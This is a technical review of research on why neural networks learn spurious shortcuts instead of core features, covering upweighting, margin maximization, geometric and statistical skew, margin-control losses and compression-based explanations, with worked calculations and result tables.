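There is no need to discard data if the model is small enough that upweighting still works. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyzed this for retraining only the last layer of a network, where the number of features d is often smaller than the number of examples n but not negligible beside it. For Gaussian data with squared error, they derived the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two classes' errors:

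r + (r − 1)·δ / (2π − δ),

where δ = d/n, π is the rare class's share of the data, and r is the ratio of common to rare examples. If π is 20% and δ is 0.2, the weight should be 7, whereas the usual choice is r = 4. As δ approaches 2π, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that no weight equalizes the errors. Upweighting in this model therefore becomes inadequate before there are as many features as examples. When it does work, it gives lower error than subsampling because it uses all the data.

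### Fitting the training data and ignoring the shortcut

Perhaps another training method could find a large model that fits every example without using the shortcut. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings no method can. Their training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. Each input is

y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + Gaussian noise,

where μ_c is the core direction, μ_s is the spurious direction, and the two are orthogonal. The number θ lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the environment. It is 1 in the first training environment, so the spurious direction agrees with the label there. The *robust error* is a classifier's error in the environment with the worst θ.

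They draw the two directions at random and let the method use each example's environment label. For suitable signal strengths and a high enough dimension, any linear classifier that separates the training data with a given positive margin has a robust error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. A classifier that fits the data and ignores the spurious direction exists, but the training data do not contain enough information to find it.

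The proof first shows that only the part of the weight vector in the span of the training examples matters. Any other part is almost orthogonal to both μ_c and μ_s, because the data give no information about where these vectors point outside that span. Fitting the first environment's examples with a positive margin requires putting enough positive weight on them, and each one adds some of μ_s to the weight vector. Examples from the second environment cannot cancel this contribution if they are too few or if the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger than the core signal.

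This result goes further than the 2020 theorem, which covers only the max-margin solution. It also applies to methods that penalize differences between environments, provided they fit all the training data. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, five such methods beat ordinary training in low dimensions. Once the dimension was high enough for them to fit every example, they lost most of this advantage.

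Wald and colleagues also proved that a two-stage method succeeds in the same setting. The first stage uses half of the data to fit one classifier per environment, w₁ and w₂. The second stage combines them as v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. Apart from noise, the spurious part of this combination is (v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂)·μ_s. The method chooses v₁ and v₂ on the other half of the data, requiring the average output on positive examples to be equal in both environments, which makes the spurious part almost vanish. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it has almost no capacity to memorize.

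One test on Waterbirds with random features added a penalty for unequal false-negative rates on land and water backgrounds. In ordinary training, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the model began to fit all the training data. In the two-stage method, the penalty narrowed the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

The theorem assumes that the learner has no prior information about which directions are core. A pretrained network may have this information because it has already learned to recognize objects on varied backgrounds. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a large pretrained network could fit its training data and still do well on minority groups.

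### Regularization and the benefit of a shortcut

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies ordinary training without upweighting. Each input has a core part and a spurious part that is correlated with it, and the label depends only on the core part. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious part, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part with one from an unrelated example and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

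They first analyzed linear regression with a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the weights. With no penalty and many more examples than dimensions, the model's reliance on the spurious feature is close to zero. A small penalty increases it, because splitting the weight between correlated features gives a smaller norm than putting it all on the core feature. The effect can be larger when the spurious feature varies mainly along a few directions. On photographs of boats and trucks, spreading the background's variation more evenly across directions reduced reliance on the background. A very large penalty also reduces reliance, but only by shrinking all the model's outputs.

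As the penalty λ increases from zero, test loss on data like the training data first falls and later rises. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still increasing with λ. Someone who tunes the penalty for ordinary test performance will therefore choose a model that partly uses the shortcut. This is reasonable if the correlation persists, but it lowers accuracy if the correlation disappears.

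Weight decay had the opposite effect in Sagawa and colleagues' large upweighted models, where it reduced worst-group error. They weighted the data so that the shortcut did not predict the label, and weight decay helped by keeping the models from memorizing the training data, which would have cancelled the weighting. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, the shortcut remains correlated with the label, and the penalty makes the model rely on it more.

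Their second theorem is about random-feature models with many more features than training examples. Such a model makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

(2d/μ₁²)·(μ̃²/n + λ/p),

where 2d is the input dimension, n is the number of examples and p is the number of random features. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. Even if λ is zero, the first term remains, so the model behaves as though someone had added a penalty. The nonlinear part gives each example an almost independent component that the model can use to memorize it, much like the noise coordinates in the 2020 theorem.

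In one experiment with λ = 0, the tanh activation function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. The theorem does not imply that reliance keeps growing with width, because adding random features lowers the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

### Where larger models do better

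Larger models do not always do worse on minority groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers and BERT, a language model, at many depths and widths without upweighting. Increasing the size did not hurt the worst group in any setting they tested. Among pretrained networks on Waterbirds, worst-group error was about 18% lower with 152 layers than with 18. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence contradicts another and can use negation as a shortcut. Networks trained from random weights did not improve with size. Since the gains appeared only with pretraining, they probably came from better pretrained features rather than the number of parameters alone.

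LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Among models that fitted all the training data, worst-group accuracy rose with size by up to 12% when the classes were balanced with a suitable method. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, it stayed level or fell. They describe the 2020 experiments as ordinary training on unbalanced classes, but larger size did harm in those experiments when the models were upweighted, so the two sets of results conflict less than LaBonte and colleagues imply.

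The effect of overparameterization also depends on the structure of the data. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analyzes random-feature regression on two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but a different relation to the output. In its theory, overparameterization always improves predictions for the minority. No feature is a shortcut that works for one group and fails for the other, so there is no trade-off between an easily learned shortcut and a noisy core feature. Subsampling the majority still helps the minority here, because it reduces the majority's influence on the fitted relation.

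## Margin maximization: relying on a shortcut when another feature predicts perfectly

The 2020 theorem about large models assumes a noisy core feature. In Waterbirds, however, the species determines the label, so the Bayes-optimal classifier ignores the background, and a network could reach near-zero training loss by recognizing the species alone. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why ordinary training still produces models that depend on the shortcut. They argue that simplicity bias does not fully explain this, because it describes a preference for linear features over nonlinear ones, and models still depend on the shortcut when both features are linear.

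### A linear task with a perfect core feature

Each input in their task has d coordinates, x = (B·z, y, δ). The first coordinate is the shortcut. Its z equals the label y in 90% of training examples and −y in the rest, and the factor B makes the coordinate larger. The second coordinate is the core feature, which always equals y. The other d − 2 coordinates, δ, are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.

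Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with B = 10 and d = 300, then tested it on data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model got fewer than 40% of the test examples right, although it classified every training example correctly and its training loss was about 10⁻⁹. It was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% accurate on the others. The model had evidently used the shortcut for the majority of the training examples and memorized the noise in the minority.

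This happened with fewer weights than examples, so overparameterization was not the cause. With 100 dimensions and 3,000 examples, a network with 200 hidden units also stayed below 50% test accuracy. Weight decay barely helped the linear model. In 800 dimensions, a tiny amount brought test accuracy to about 50%, and larger amounts made accuracy lower than it was without weight decay.

### Why the shortcut can give a larger margin

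The max-margin solution is the one with the smallest norm. The core feature alone needs a weight of 1, and therefore a squared norm of 1, to give every training example a margin of one. Because the shortcut is amplified, a weight of 0.1 on it gives every majority example the same margin. This weight gives minority examples a margin of −1, but the model can correct these with the noise coordinates.

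Suppose that there are 1,000 training examples, 100 of them in the minority, and 2,000 noise coordinates. Treat the noise vectors as orthogonal, each with a squared length of 2,000. Let the core feature contribute 1 − s to the margin of each majority example and the shortcut s. A minority example then has a margin of 1 − 2s and needs another 2s from its noise, which adds (2s)²/2,000 to the squared norm. The total is

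(1 − s)² + s²/100 + 100·(2s)²/2,000,

which is lowest when s is about 0.83.

| Classifier | Core | Shortcut | Noise | Total squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut, with noise for the minority | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mixture (0.17 core, 0.83 shortcut), with noise for the minority | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The mixture needs less than a fifth of the squared norm that the core feature needs alone. But memorized noise does not help with new examples, so the mixture gives new minority examples an average margin of −0.65 and misclassifies about 96% of them. Real noise vectors overlap somewhat, which increases the norm that memorization needs, but not enough to change the outcome here.

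If there are k minority examples and about d noise coordinates, the shortcut outweighs the core feature in this calculation whenever 1/B² + 4k/d < 1. When B is large, this requires only slightly more than four noise coordinates per minority example. Even with B = 1, the shortcut would supply 45% of the margin, so amplification matters less than it seems. The result arises mainly because using noise spread over many coordinates adds little to the weight norm.

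Puli and colleagues proved a general version. For some constants C₁ and C₂ and a large enough number of examples n, if k < n/10, d ≥ C₁k·log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k), then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin solution than the core feature does. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%.

The proof finds a lower bound on the norm of any solution that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut, then constructs a shortcut-based solution with a smaller norm. The constructed solution's noise weights are a multiple of the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. These weights raise the minority margins in proportion to d but change the majority margins only in proportion to √(kd). A corollary extends the result to models with fewer parameters than examples if the minority is small enough.

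The proof supports the mechanism, but its constants are too large for the theorem to cover the experiment. C₁ is about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 training examples, even one minority example requires about 45 million dimensions. The corollary needs more than 100 million training examples.

The experiment's result may have a different cause. With 1,000 examples in 300 dimensions, the noise vectors are far from orthogonal, so memorizing one example disturbs the predictions on many others. By a standard calculation for Gaussian noise, the smallest-norm classifier that relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature has a squared norm of about 1.6, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the core feature alone. The max-margin solution should therefore rely mainly on the core feature, and the trained model was probably still far from it. Slow convergence could explain this, or an optimizer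 such as Adam that converges to a different solution. In 200 dimensions, where there was less noise to memorize, the trained model still gave the shortcut some weight but classified every test example correctly.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, had already looked for the causes of shortcut reliance in tasks that should be easy, where the core feature determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut is a separate two-valued coordinate that is independent of the core feature given the label.

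The simplest such task has four kinds of example, in which the core feature is 1 or −1 and the shortcut is B or −B. The max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, no matter how rare the minority examples are. Real data must therefore have some property this task lacks.

One such property is that fitting more examples requires larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues passed handwritten digits through 50,000 random ReLU features and fitted max-margin classifiers to separate the digits below five from the rest. The norm of the classifier's weights grew with the number of training images. They did not explain why, but suspected that larger samples include more of the rare, difficult images.

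This makes a small minority cheaper to fit than the whole dataset, a difference that Nagarajan and colleagues call *geometric skew*. A classifier can use the shortcut for the majority and fit only the minority with the core feature. Let r be the smallest norm that fits the minority without the shortcut, divided by the smallest norm that fits all the data without it. If the shortcut's values are 1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin solution satisfies, apart from small correction terms,

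1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The lower limit is uninformative once r exceeds 0.25.

To test the effect, the researchers added a coordinate with values of 100 and −100 to the digit features and reversed its relation to the label in the test data. As they raised the coordinate's agreement with the training labels from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily.

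The illustration with 2,000 noise coordinates has the same kind of skew. Without the shortcut, fitting the 100 minority examples takes a squared norm of about 0.05, and fitting all 1,000 examples takes about 0.33.

Geometric skew can also produce a shortcut that is hard to notice in the data, because the feature is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 99.9% of them bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test image was greenish.

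Their explanation is that subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a slightly dimmer copy of the original photograph if the image is bluish, but a negative if it is greenish. A pattern in this difference that identifies dogs in bluish images therefore gives the wrong answer on greenish ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

### Statistical skew

The four-point task has no geometric skew, but gradient descent still gives the shortcut some weight for a very long time. At the start of training, all examples count equally in the gradient. If the shortcut agrees with the label on a fraction p of them, the average push on its weight is proportional to 2p − 1. Later updates can correct this, but only slowly, because the gradients are very small by then. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect *statistical skew*.

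They solved the case with B = 1 exactly for the exponential loss e^(−u), which behaves much like the logistic loss once margins are large. After training for time t, with very small steps, the weights are

core: ½·[log(1 + 2pt) + log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)],

shortcut: ½·[log(1 + 2pt) − log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

The shortcut's weight levels off at ½·log(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 when p is 90%. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically:

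| Training time t | Shortcut weight as a share of core weight (p = 90%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% |
| 100,000,000 | 6% |

The core weight is always larger than the shortcut weight, so the classifier makes no mistakes on the four points. The shortcut weight causes errors only if the shortcut takes larger values in new data. Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that, in any of their easy tasks without geometric skew, the shortcut's relative influence shrinks like 1/log t, and that it shrinks more slowly when p is higher.

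To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, they made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. They built a second dataset by duplicating the images whose shortcut agreed until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates do not change which classifier has the largest margin, so any difference in how much the networks rely on the shortcut must come from the course of training.

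Networks trained on the second dataset were indeed more sensitive to changes in the shortcut, and the same happened in a version with CIFAR-10 photographs. In the photograph version, even networks trained on the balanced data were not completely robust. The researchers suspect that deep networks also rely on shortcuts for reasons that the linear theory leaves out.

### Two kinds of margin

Margin maximization is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks end up with decision boundaries very close to their inputs, because the two results concern different margins.

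In the linear illustration above, the core feature alone keeps every training example at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and the mixture keeps them at about 2.4. The shortcut-based classifier therefore has a wide input-space margin on its training data. It fails because new minority examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

For a deep network, the theory concerns the margin relative to the norm of all the weights, or, if only the last layer is trained, distance in the space of hidden features. Neither has to match distance in the input. Suppose the shortcut is 1 or −1 in the input and a hidden layer multiplies it by 10 before the last layer. The max-margin last layer is then the same mixture as before, with a distance of 2.4 in the hidden features. But the shortcut needs to change only a tenth as much in the input to have the same effect, so the distance in the input is only about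 1.1. A classifier chosen to maximize distance in the input would reach 1.35, with the shortcut supplying 45% of the margin instead of 83%.

### Uniform margins and margin control

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. If it also uses a shortcut that has exceptions, margins rise on the examples where the shortcut holds and fall on the exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore propose *uniform margins* as a better goal than large ones.

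They proved that, in their linear task with fewer dimensions than examples, a classifier with the same positive margin on every training example uses only the core feature. Using the shortcut would make the margins differ between examples, and there are too few noise coordinates to cancel those differences exactly for every example.

The guarantee depends on both conditions. A shortcut without exceptions can produce uniform margins on its own, which is consistent with the failure of spectral decoupling on the four-tile collages. When there are more dimensions than examples, a model can also use noise to make the margins uniform. In the 2,000-coordinate illustration, the mixture gives every training example a margin of exactly one, so requiring uniform margins would not rule it out. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that overparameterized models have many uniform-margin solutions, and they rely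 on experiments to show that weight decay tends to select a good one.

They tested four *margin-control* losses. Each falls as the margin u grows, up to some point, and then rises again:

- **Damping** applies the logistic loss to u·(1 − σ(u/T)) instead of u, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and T is a constant. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. (The main text gives 0.278T, which is the damped value at that point and not the margin.)
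- **Stitching** uses the ordinary logistic loss up to a chosen margin and its mirror image beyond that.
- **The log penalty** adds λ·log(1 + f(x)²) to the logistic loss.
- **The squared penalty** adds λ·f(x)² and is the same as spectral decoupling.

All four raised test accuracy on the linear task to 100% or close to it. The theory of gradient starvation does not easily explain this result for the squared penalty, because its two-feature theorem requires different examples to be almost orthogonal. In the linear task, two examples with the same label and shortcut have an average inner product of 101. Uniform margins explain the result without assuming near-orthogonality.

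Puli and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. They compared their losses with two methods that first train an ordinary model to guess which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice (JTT) then gives extra weight to the examples that the first model got wrong, while Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains a second model to represent examples of the same class alike. The first number in each cell is worst-group accuracy when the researchers used group labels to choose the settings, and the second is accuracy when they used only class labels:

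| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| JTT | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| CNC | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Damping | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| Stitching | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| Log penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
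| Squared penalty | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat ordinary training in every column. The advantage over JTT and CNC was clearest without group labels. That setting is more realistic because people often don't know which shortcuts their data contain.

The averages come from only two runs, though, and the results of ordinary training on CelebA varied widely between the two. The losses also had separate settings for each class, so part of the gain may come from shifting the balance between classes, as with spectral decoupling on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was well below what Kirichenko and colleagues achieved by retraining the last layer, although their method needs a group-balanced set of examples.

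Ordinary training was also very sensitive to learning rate and weight decay. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy exceeded 60% with only two of eight combinations of these settings. Every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight, after the researchers had tuned the loss's own settings for each combination. In the best ordinary run, which had a high learning rate and strong weight decay, the loss stayed near 0.4 on both majority and minority examples. Puli and colleagues suggest that such settings work by stopping the margins from growing, which makes them a crude form of margin control.

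### When the core feature is noisy

If the core feature is noisy, using it alone no longer gives uniform margins, and adding the shortcut can make them more even. Puli and colleagues leave this case to future work. They found that some of CelebA's hair-color labels are wrong or doubtful, but their losses still helped on that dataset.

Theory suggests that more noise would increase reliance on the shortcut. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* points out that the max-margin classifier on whitened data, in which the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, has the smallest average squared margin among all classifiers whose margins are at least one. Whitening therefore favors uniform margins too. The paper's main theorem covers a task much like the linear one above, but with more noise coordinates than examples and Gaussian noise of standard deviation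 σ added to both the core feature and the shortcut. If the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time before this noise is added, and σ is 0.1, the core feature contributes 0.97 to the average majority margin and the shortcut contributes 0.02. With σ = 1, the contributions are 0.40 and 0.24.

Strong margin control can even do worse than ordinary training. Suppose only the core feature in Puli and colleagues' task is noisy, with a variance of 0.45, so it gives the right label about 93% of the time. With unlimited data, ordinary logistic regression finds the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gets about 77% of minority examples right. A very strong squared penalty instead leads to the same boundary as training with squared error, as Lim and colleagues proved for linear networks. This boundary weights the core feature and the shortcut equally and gets only 50% of minority examples right.

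Lim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small ReLU network on four clusters of points in a plane. Under the squared penalty with λ = 1, the network's boundary moved to where squared error would put it. In their other cluster tests, the boundary tilted toward the larger clusters only when the points within each cluster were widely scattered, as their formula for linear networks predicts. They conclude that margin maximization is only one cause of shortcut learning.

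## How the amount and balance of training data change the feature learned

Margin maximization describes where training on a fixed dataset ends up. But the same network can rely on different features depending on how many examples it gets and how often the shortcut fails in them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives the dataset size at which a network should switch from one feature to another.

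### Learning as compression

They use the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest description of it. Suppose that someone already has the inputs and needs the labels. A sender can transmit a model first and then, for each example, only the information that the model's prediction leaves out. A label to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. For N examples, the expected total is

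L + N·c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and c is the average number of bits per label. The first term is a fixed cost, while the second grows with the dataset.

A model that uses the core feature often has a larger L than one that uses a shortcut, but a smaller c. The two totals are equal when

N = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (c_shortcut − c_core).

If the core model takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut model but saves 0.25 bits per example, the shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 20,000 examples, and the core feature does beyond that.

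How much the core feature saves depends on how often the shortcut is wrong. If the core feature is always right and the model knows the shortcut's error rate e, the saving per example is the entropy −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). Keeping the 5,000 extra bits gives:

| Shortcut's error rate | Bits saved per example | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 10,700 examples |
| 5% | 0.29 | 17,500 examples |
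| 1% | 0.08 | 62,000 examples |
| 0% | 0 | Never |

The last row agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore complex features when a simple one predicts perfectly. The same calculation fits their noisy-slab experiment, where the slabs helped on only about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples. Using the slabs could save at most about one bit on each of these, or about 4,000 bits in total, which may have been fewer than the number needed to learn them.

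The formula also predicts that too much data can make a network learn something other than the core feature. The training data may come from several environments, such as hospitals, that leave recognizable traces in the input. A model that identifies the environment can use whatever correlations hold there, and this may predict the training labels better than the core feature does. Suppose that such a model takes 30,000 more bits to describe than the core model and saves another 0.1 bits per example. The core model then gives the shortest description only between 20,000 and 300,000 examples, and the environment-specific model gives the shortest one above that. A network trained on more than 300,000 examples would therefore do worse in a new environment than one trained on a dataset within that range.

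This window may not exist. If the environment model took only 5,000 more bits than the core model and saved 0.5 bits per example, the best description would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment model at about 13,000 examples, and the core feature would never be best.

### Digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on the task of telling whether a handwritten digit is below five. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, green goes with low digits and red with high ones, and in the other the colors are reversed. The last column of pixels in each image contains a watermark, one of K random patterns that occur only in the image's environment.

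In the first test, there was no watermark and a quarter of the images came from the second environment. Color therefore predicted the label 75% of the time and left 0.81 bits per label to encode, while perfect digit recognition would leave none. Networks relied on color when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on more.

In the second test, the environments were equally common, so color alone gave no information about the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colors, so a network using only the digit could reach at most 85% accuracy and a loss no lower than 0.61 bits per label. A network that recognized the watermark could identify the environment and then use the color to predict every label, including the flipped ones. With K = 50, this required learning 100 patterns. As the amount of training data grew, the networks first relied more on the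 digit, then less as they began to use the watermark.

To predict where these switches would occur, the researchers needed L for each feature. They scrambled everything in the images except that feature, trained new networks on larger and larger samples, and measured how well each network predicted the next block of examples. The description length is the amount by which the total loss on these blocks exceeds the final network's loss. If a network guessed at random on the first 1,000 examples and then predicted perfectly, the feature's description length would be 1,000 bits. The researchers also included partly trained versions of each model, which have shorter description lengths but predict less well.

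Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. Noisier colors made networks stop relying on color sooner, and more watermark patterns delayed the switch away from the digit. The switches were more gradual than predicted, probably because a real network can use two features at once, while each model in the theory uses only one.

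This is better evidence than a measure of simplicity based on which feature the trained network uses, because the researchers separately measured how many examples a network needs to learn each feature. But this measurement doesn't explain why digits need more examples than colors. The experiments also used only a small fully connected network with two hidden layers, since estimating the number of examples needed requires training many networks from scratch.

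Limiting the dataset so that a network keeps using the core feature would be hard in practice, because someone would have to know the range of dataset sizes that has this effect. Pretraining seems more useful. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains part of the description of the core feature, so it should need fewer examples to switch to that feature.

### When a more reliable shortcut helps

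Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that making a shortcut less reliable made the core feature harder for small transformers to learn, although we would expect the opposite on this account.

Each of their inputs is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether the sum is even or odd. The shortcut is whether the largest number is even or odd. For 3, 8, 15, 2 and 6, the sum is 34 and the largest number is 15, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The researchers trained on 16,384 lists and tested on lists where the shortcut was always wrong. They counted a run as a success if it ever reached 100% accuracy on this test, which they checked every 100 passes through the data. Each figure comes from 30 runs:

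| Transformer | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The two-layer models did best when the shortcut was right 90% of the time and worst when it was uninformative. The one-layer models with one head, a unit that sets how much weight each position in the input gets, showed the reverse.

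By the compression formula, the true rule would save 16,384 bits on the training set if the shortcut is uninformative, but only about 7,700 if the shortcut is right 90% of the time. The two-layer models failed when the shortcut was uninformative, even though the rule would save more bits in that case. They may have memorized the training lists, or the rule may have been too hard for gradient descent to find. Training isn't guaranteed to reach the solution with the shortest description length.

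The result held when the shortcut was the parity of the *first* number. The two-layer, two-head models then succeeded in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs. Chou and Hoang also replaced parity with the remainder after division by three, which a random guess gets right a third of the time. With the first number's remainder as the shortcut, these models succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, 0% when it was right 33% of the time, and 90% when it was right 50% of the time. Moving the shortcut's accuracy away from chance in either direction helped, even when the shortcut was wrong 85% of the time.

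### Does the minority take over training?

Chou and Hoang attribute the benefit to *shortcut saturation*. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the majority examples contribute little gradient, as in gradient starvation, while each minority example still contributes a large one. They argue that a two-layer model can use this gradient to learn the true rule, while a one-layer model has no spare capacity to do so.

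Their measurements are consistent with part of this explanation. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, all the models first learned to attend mainly to the largest number. The two-layer, two-head models that learned the rule ended training with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% for those that didn't. On test sets of equal size, the gradient from lists where the shortcut was wrong was about 17 times as large as the gradient from lists where it was right. In one-layer, one-head models, which never learned the rule at this setting, it was about nine times as large.

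But a large gradient per example does not mean that the minority dominates training. Suppose a network uses a 90% shortcut with exactly 90% confidence. It assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 on majority examples and 0.1 on minority ones, so the gradient factors are 0.1 and 0.9. This gives the ninefold ratio seen in the one-layer models. The training set also contains nine times as many majority examples, however, so the two groups contribute equally to the total:

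0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

If the shortcut were uninformative, each group would contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the shortcut reduces the total gradient available for learning the core feature. When the shortcut is right a fraction r of the time, the gradient for the core feature is 4r(1 − r) times as large as it would be without the correlation, or 36% when r is 0.9 and 4% when r is 0.99. Qiu and colleagues derived the same factor for a network that has already learned the shortcut.

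Saturation alone is a weak explanation. With the ratio of 17 in the two-layer models, the minority's total would be nearly twice the majority's, but that ratio is an average over widely varying models at the end of training, and most of them had already learned the rule at some point.

The shortcut more likely helps because learning it gives the network part of the true rule. The parity of the sum matches that of the largest number whenever the other four add up to an even number. To use the shortcut, the network must learn which numbers are even, which it also needs to know to work out the parity of the sum. When the shortcut is uninformative, knowing the parity of any one number does not improve predictions, so training does not reinforce this first step.

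Chou and Hoang's measurements support this. They scored how well the heads' outputs separated even numbers from odd ones, with a maximum possible score of 0.867. When the two-layer, two-head models relied most on the size of the numbers, the average score was 0.80 with the 90% shortcut and 0.29 with the uninformative one. The shared step would also explain the results with remainders, because a shortcut that is usually wrong still rewards a network for learning the remainder of the first number. A shortcut unrelated to parity, such as a colored marker, would be a good test of this explanation.

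The researchers say their evidence for the mechanism is correlational, because they did not intervene on the gradients or the attention. Many of the solutions were also unstable. When weight decay was raised from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100% accuracy at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later returned to relying almost completely on the shortcut.

The role of depth is uncertain too. When the label was the sum's remainder after division by three and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, the best one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer model in 27%. Two-layer, two-head models succeeded in all ten runs at every setting, including the balanced one, when the numbers in the original task ran only from 0 to 10. Balanced data therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning the rule when it can do so without help.

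These tasks are all tiny, and Chou and Hoang did not test any debiasing method. Their results are therefore a poor reason to avoid subsampling the majority when training on photographs, where a network can learn to recognize birds without first learning the background.

### More examples, slower learning

*Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) found that the amount of data can also change how quickly a network learns the hidden-parity features described earlier, taken one at a time. In 10,000 updates, transformers reliably learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, but they could not learn features of 12 bits or more when every batch consisted of new examples. Fully connected networks showed the usual benefit from more data, learning features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000.

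The results for transformers on an 18-bit feature show two different kinds of failure. In the last two columns, the number of updates grows with the dataset, so that each example appears about 320 times:

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 updates | Test accuracy, 10,000 updates | Training accuracy, scaled updates | Test accuracy, scaled updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
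| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 updates, the transformers memorized the training set. With 80,000 examples, they had barely begun to learn, but more updates solved the problem. A network that ignores a complex feature in a large dataset may only need longer training.

The paper argues that larger datasets slow transformers' learning even when the number of updates grows in proportion. On a 22-bit feature, training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples but 77% with 240,000. This is weak evidence because test accuracy rose from 60% to 70% with the larger dataset, so the smaller one was probably just easier to memorize.

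Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) make a better case for small datasets in *Less Data, Faster Training*. They trained a two-layer network on the parity of six bits out of 20, using the entire dataset for every update. With 16,384 examples, training took about 1,500 updates. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs, it took more than 2,000, and each update required 64 times as much computation. Every example appeared once per update in both cases, so more frequent repetition can't explain the difference.

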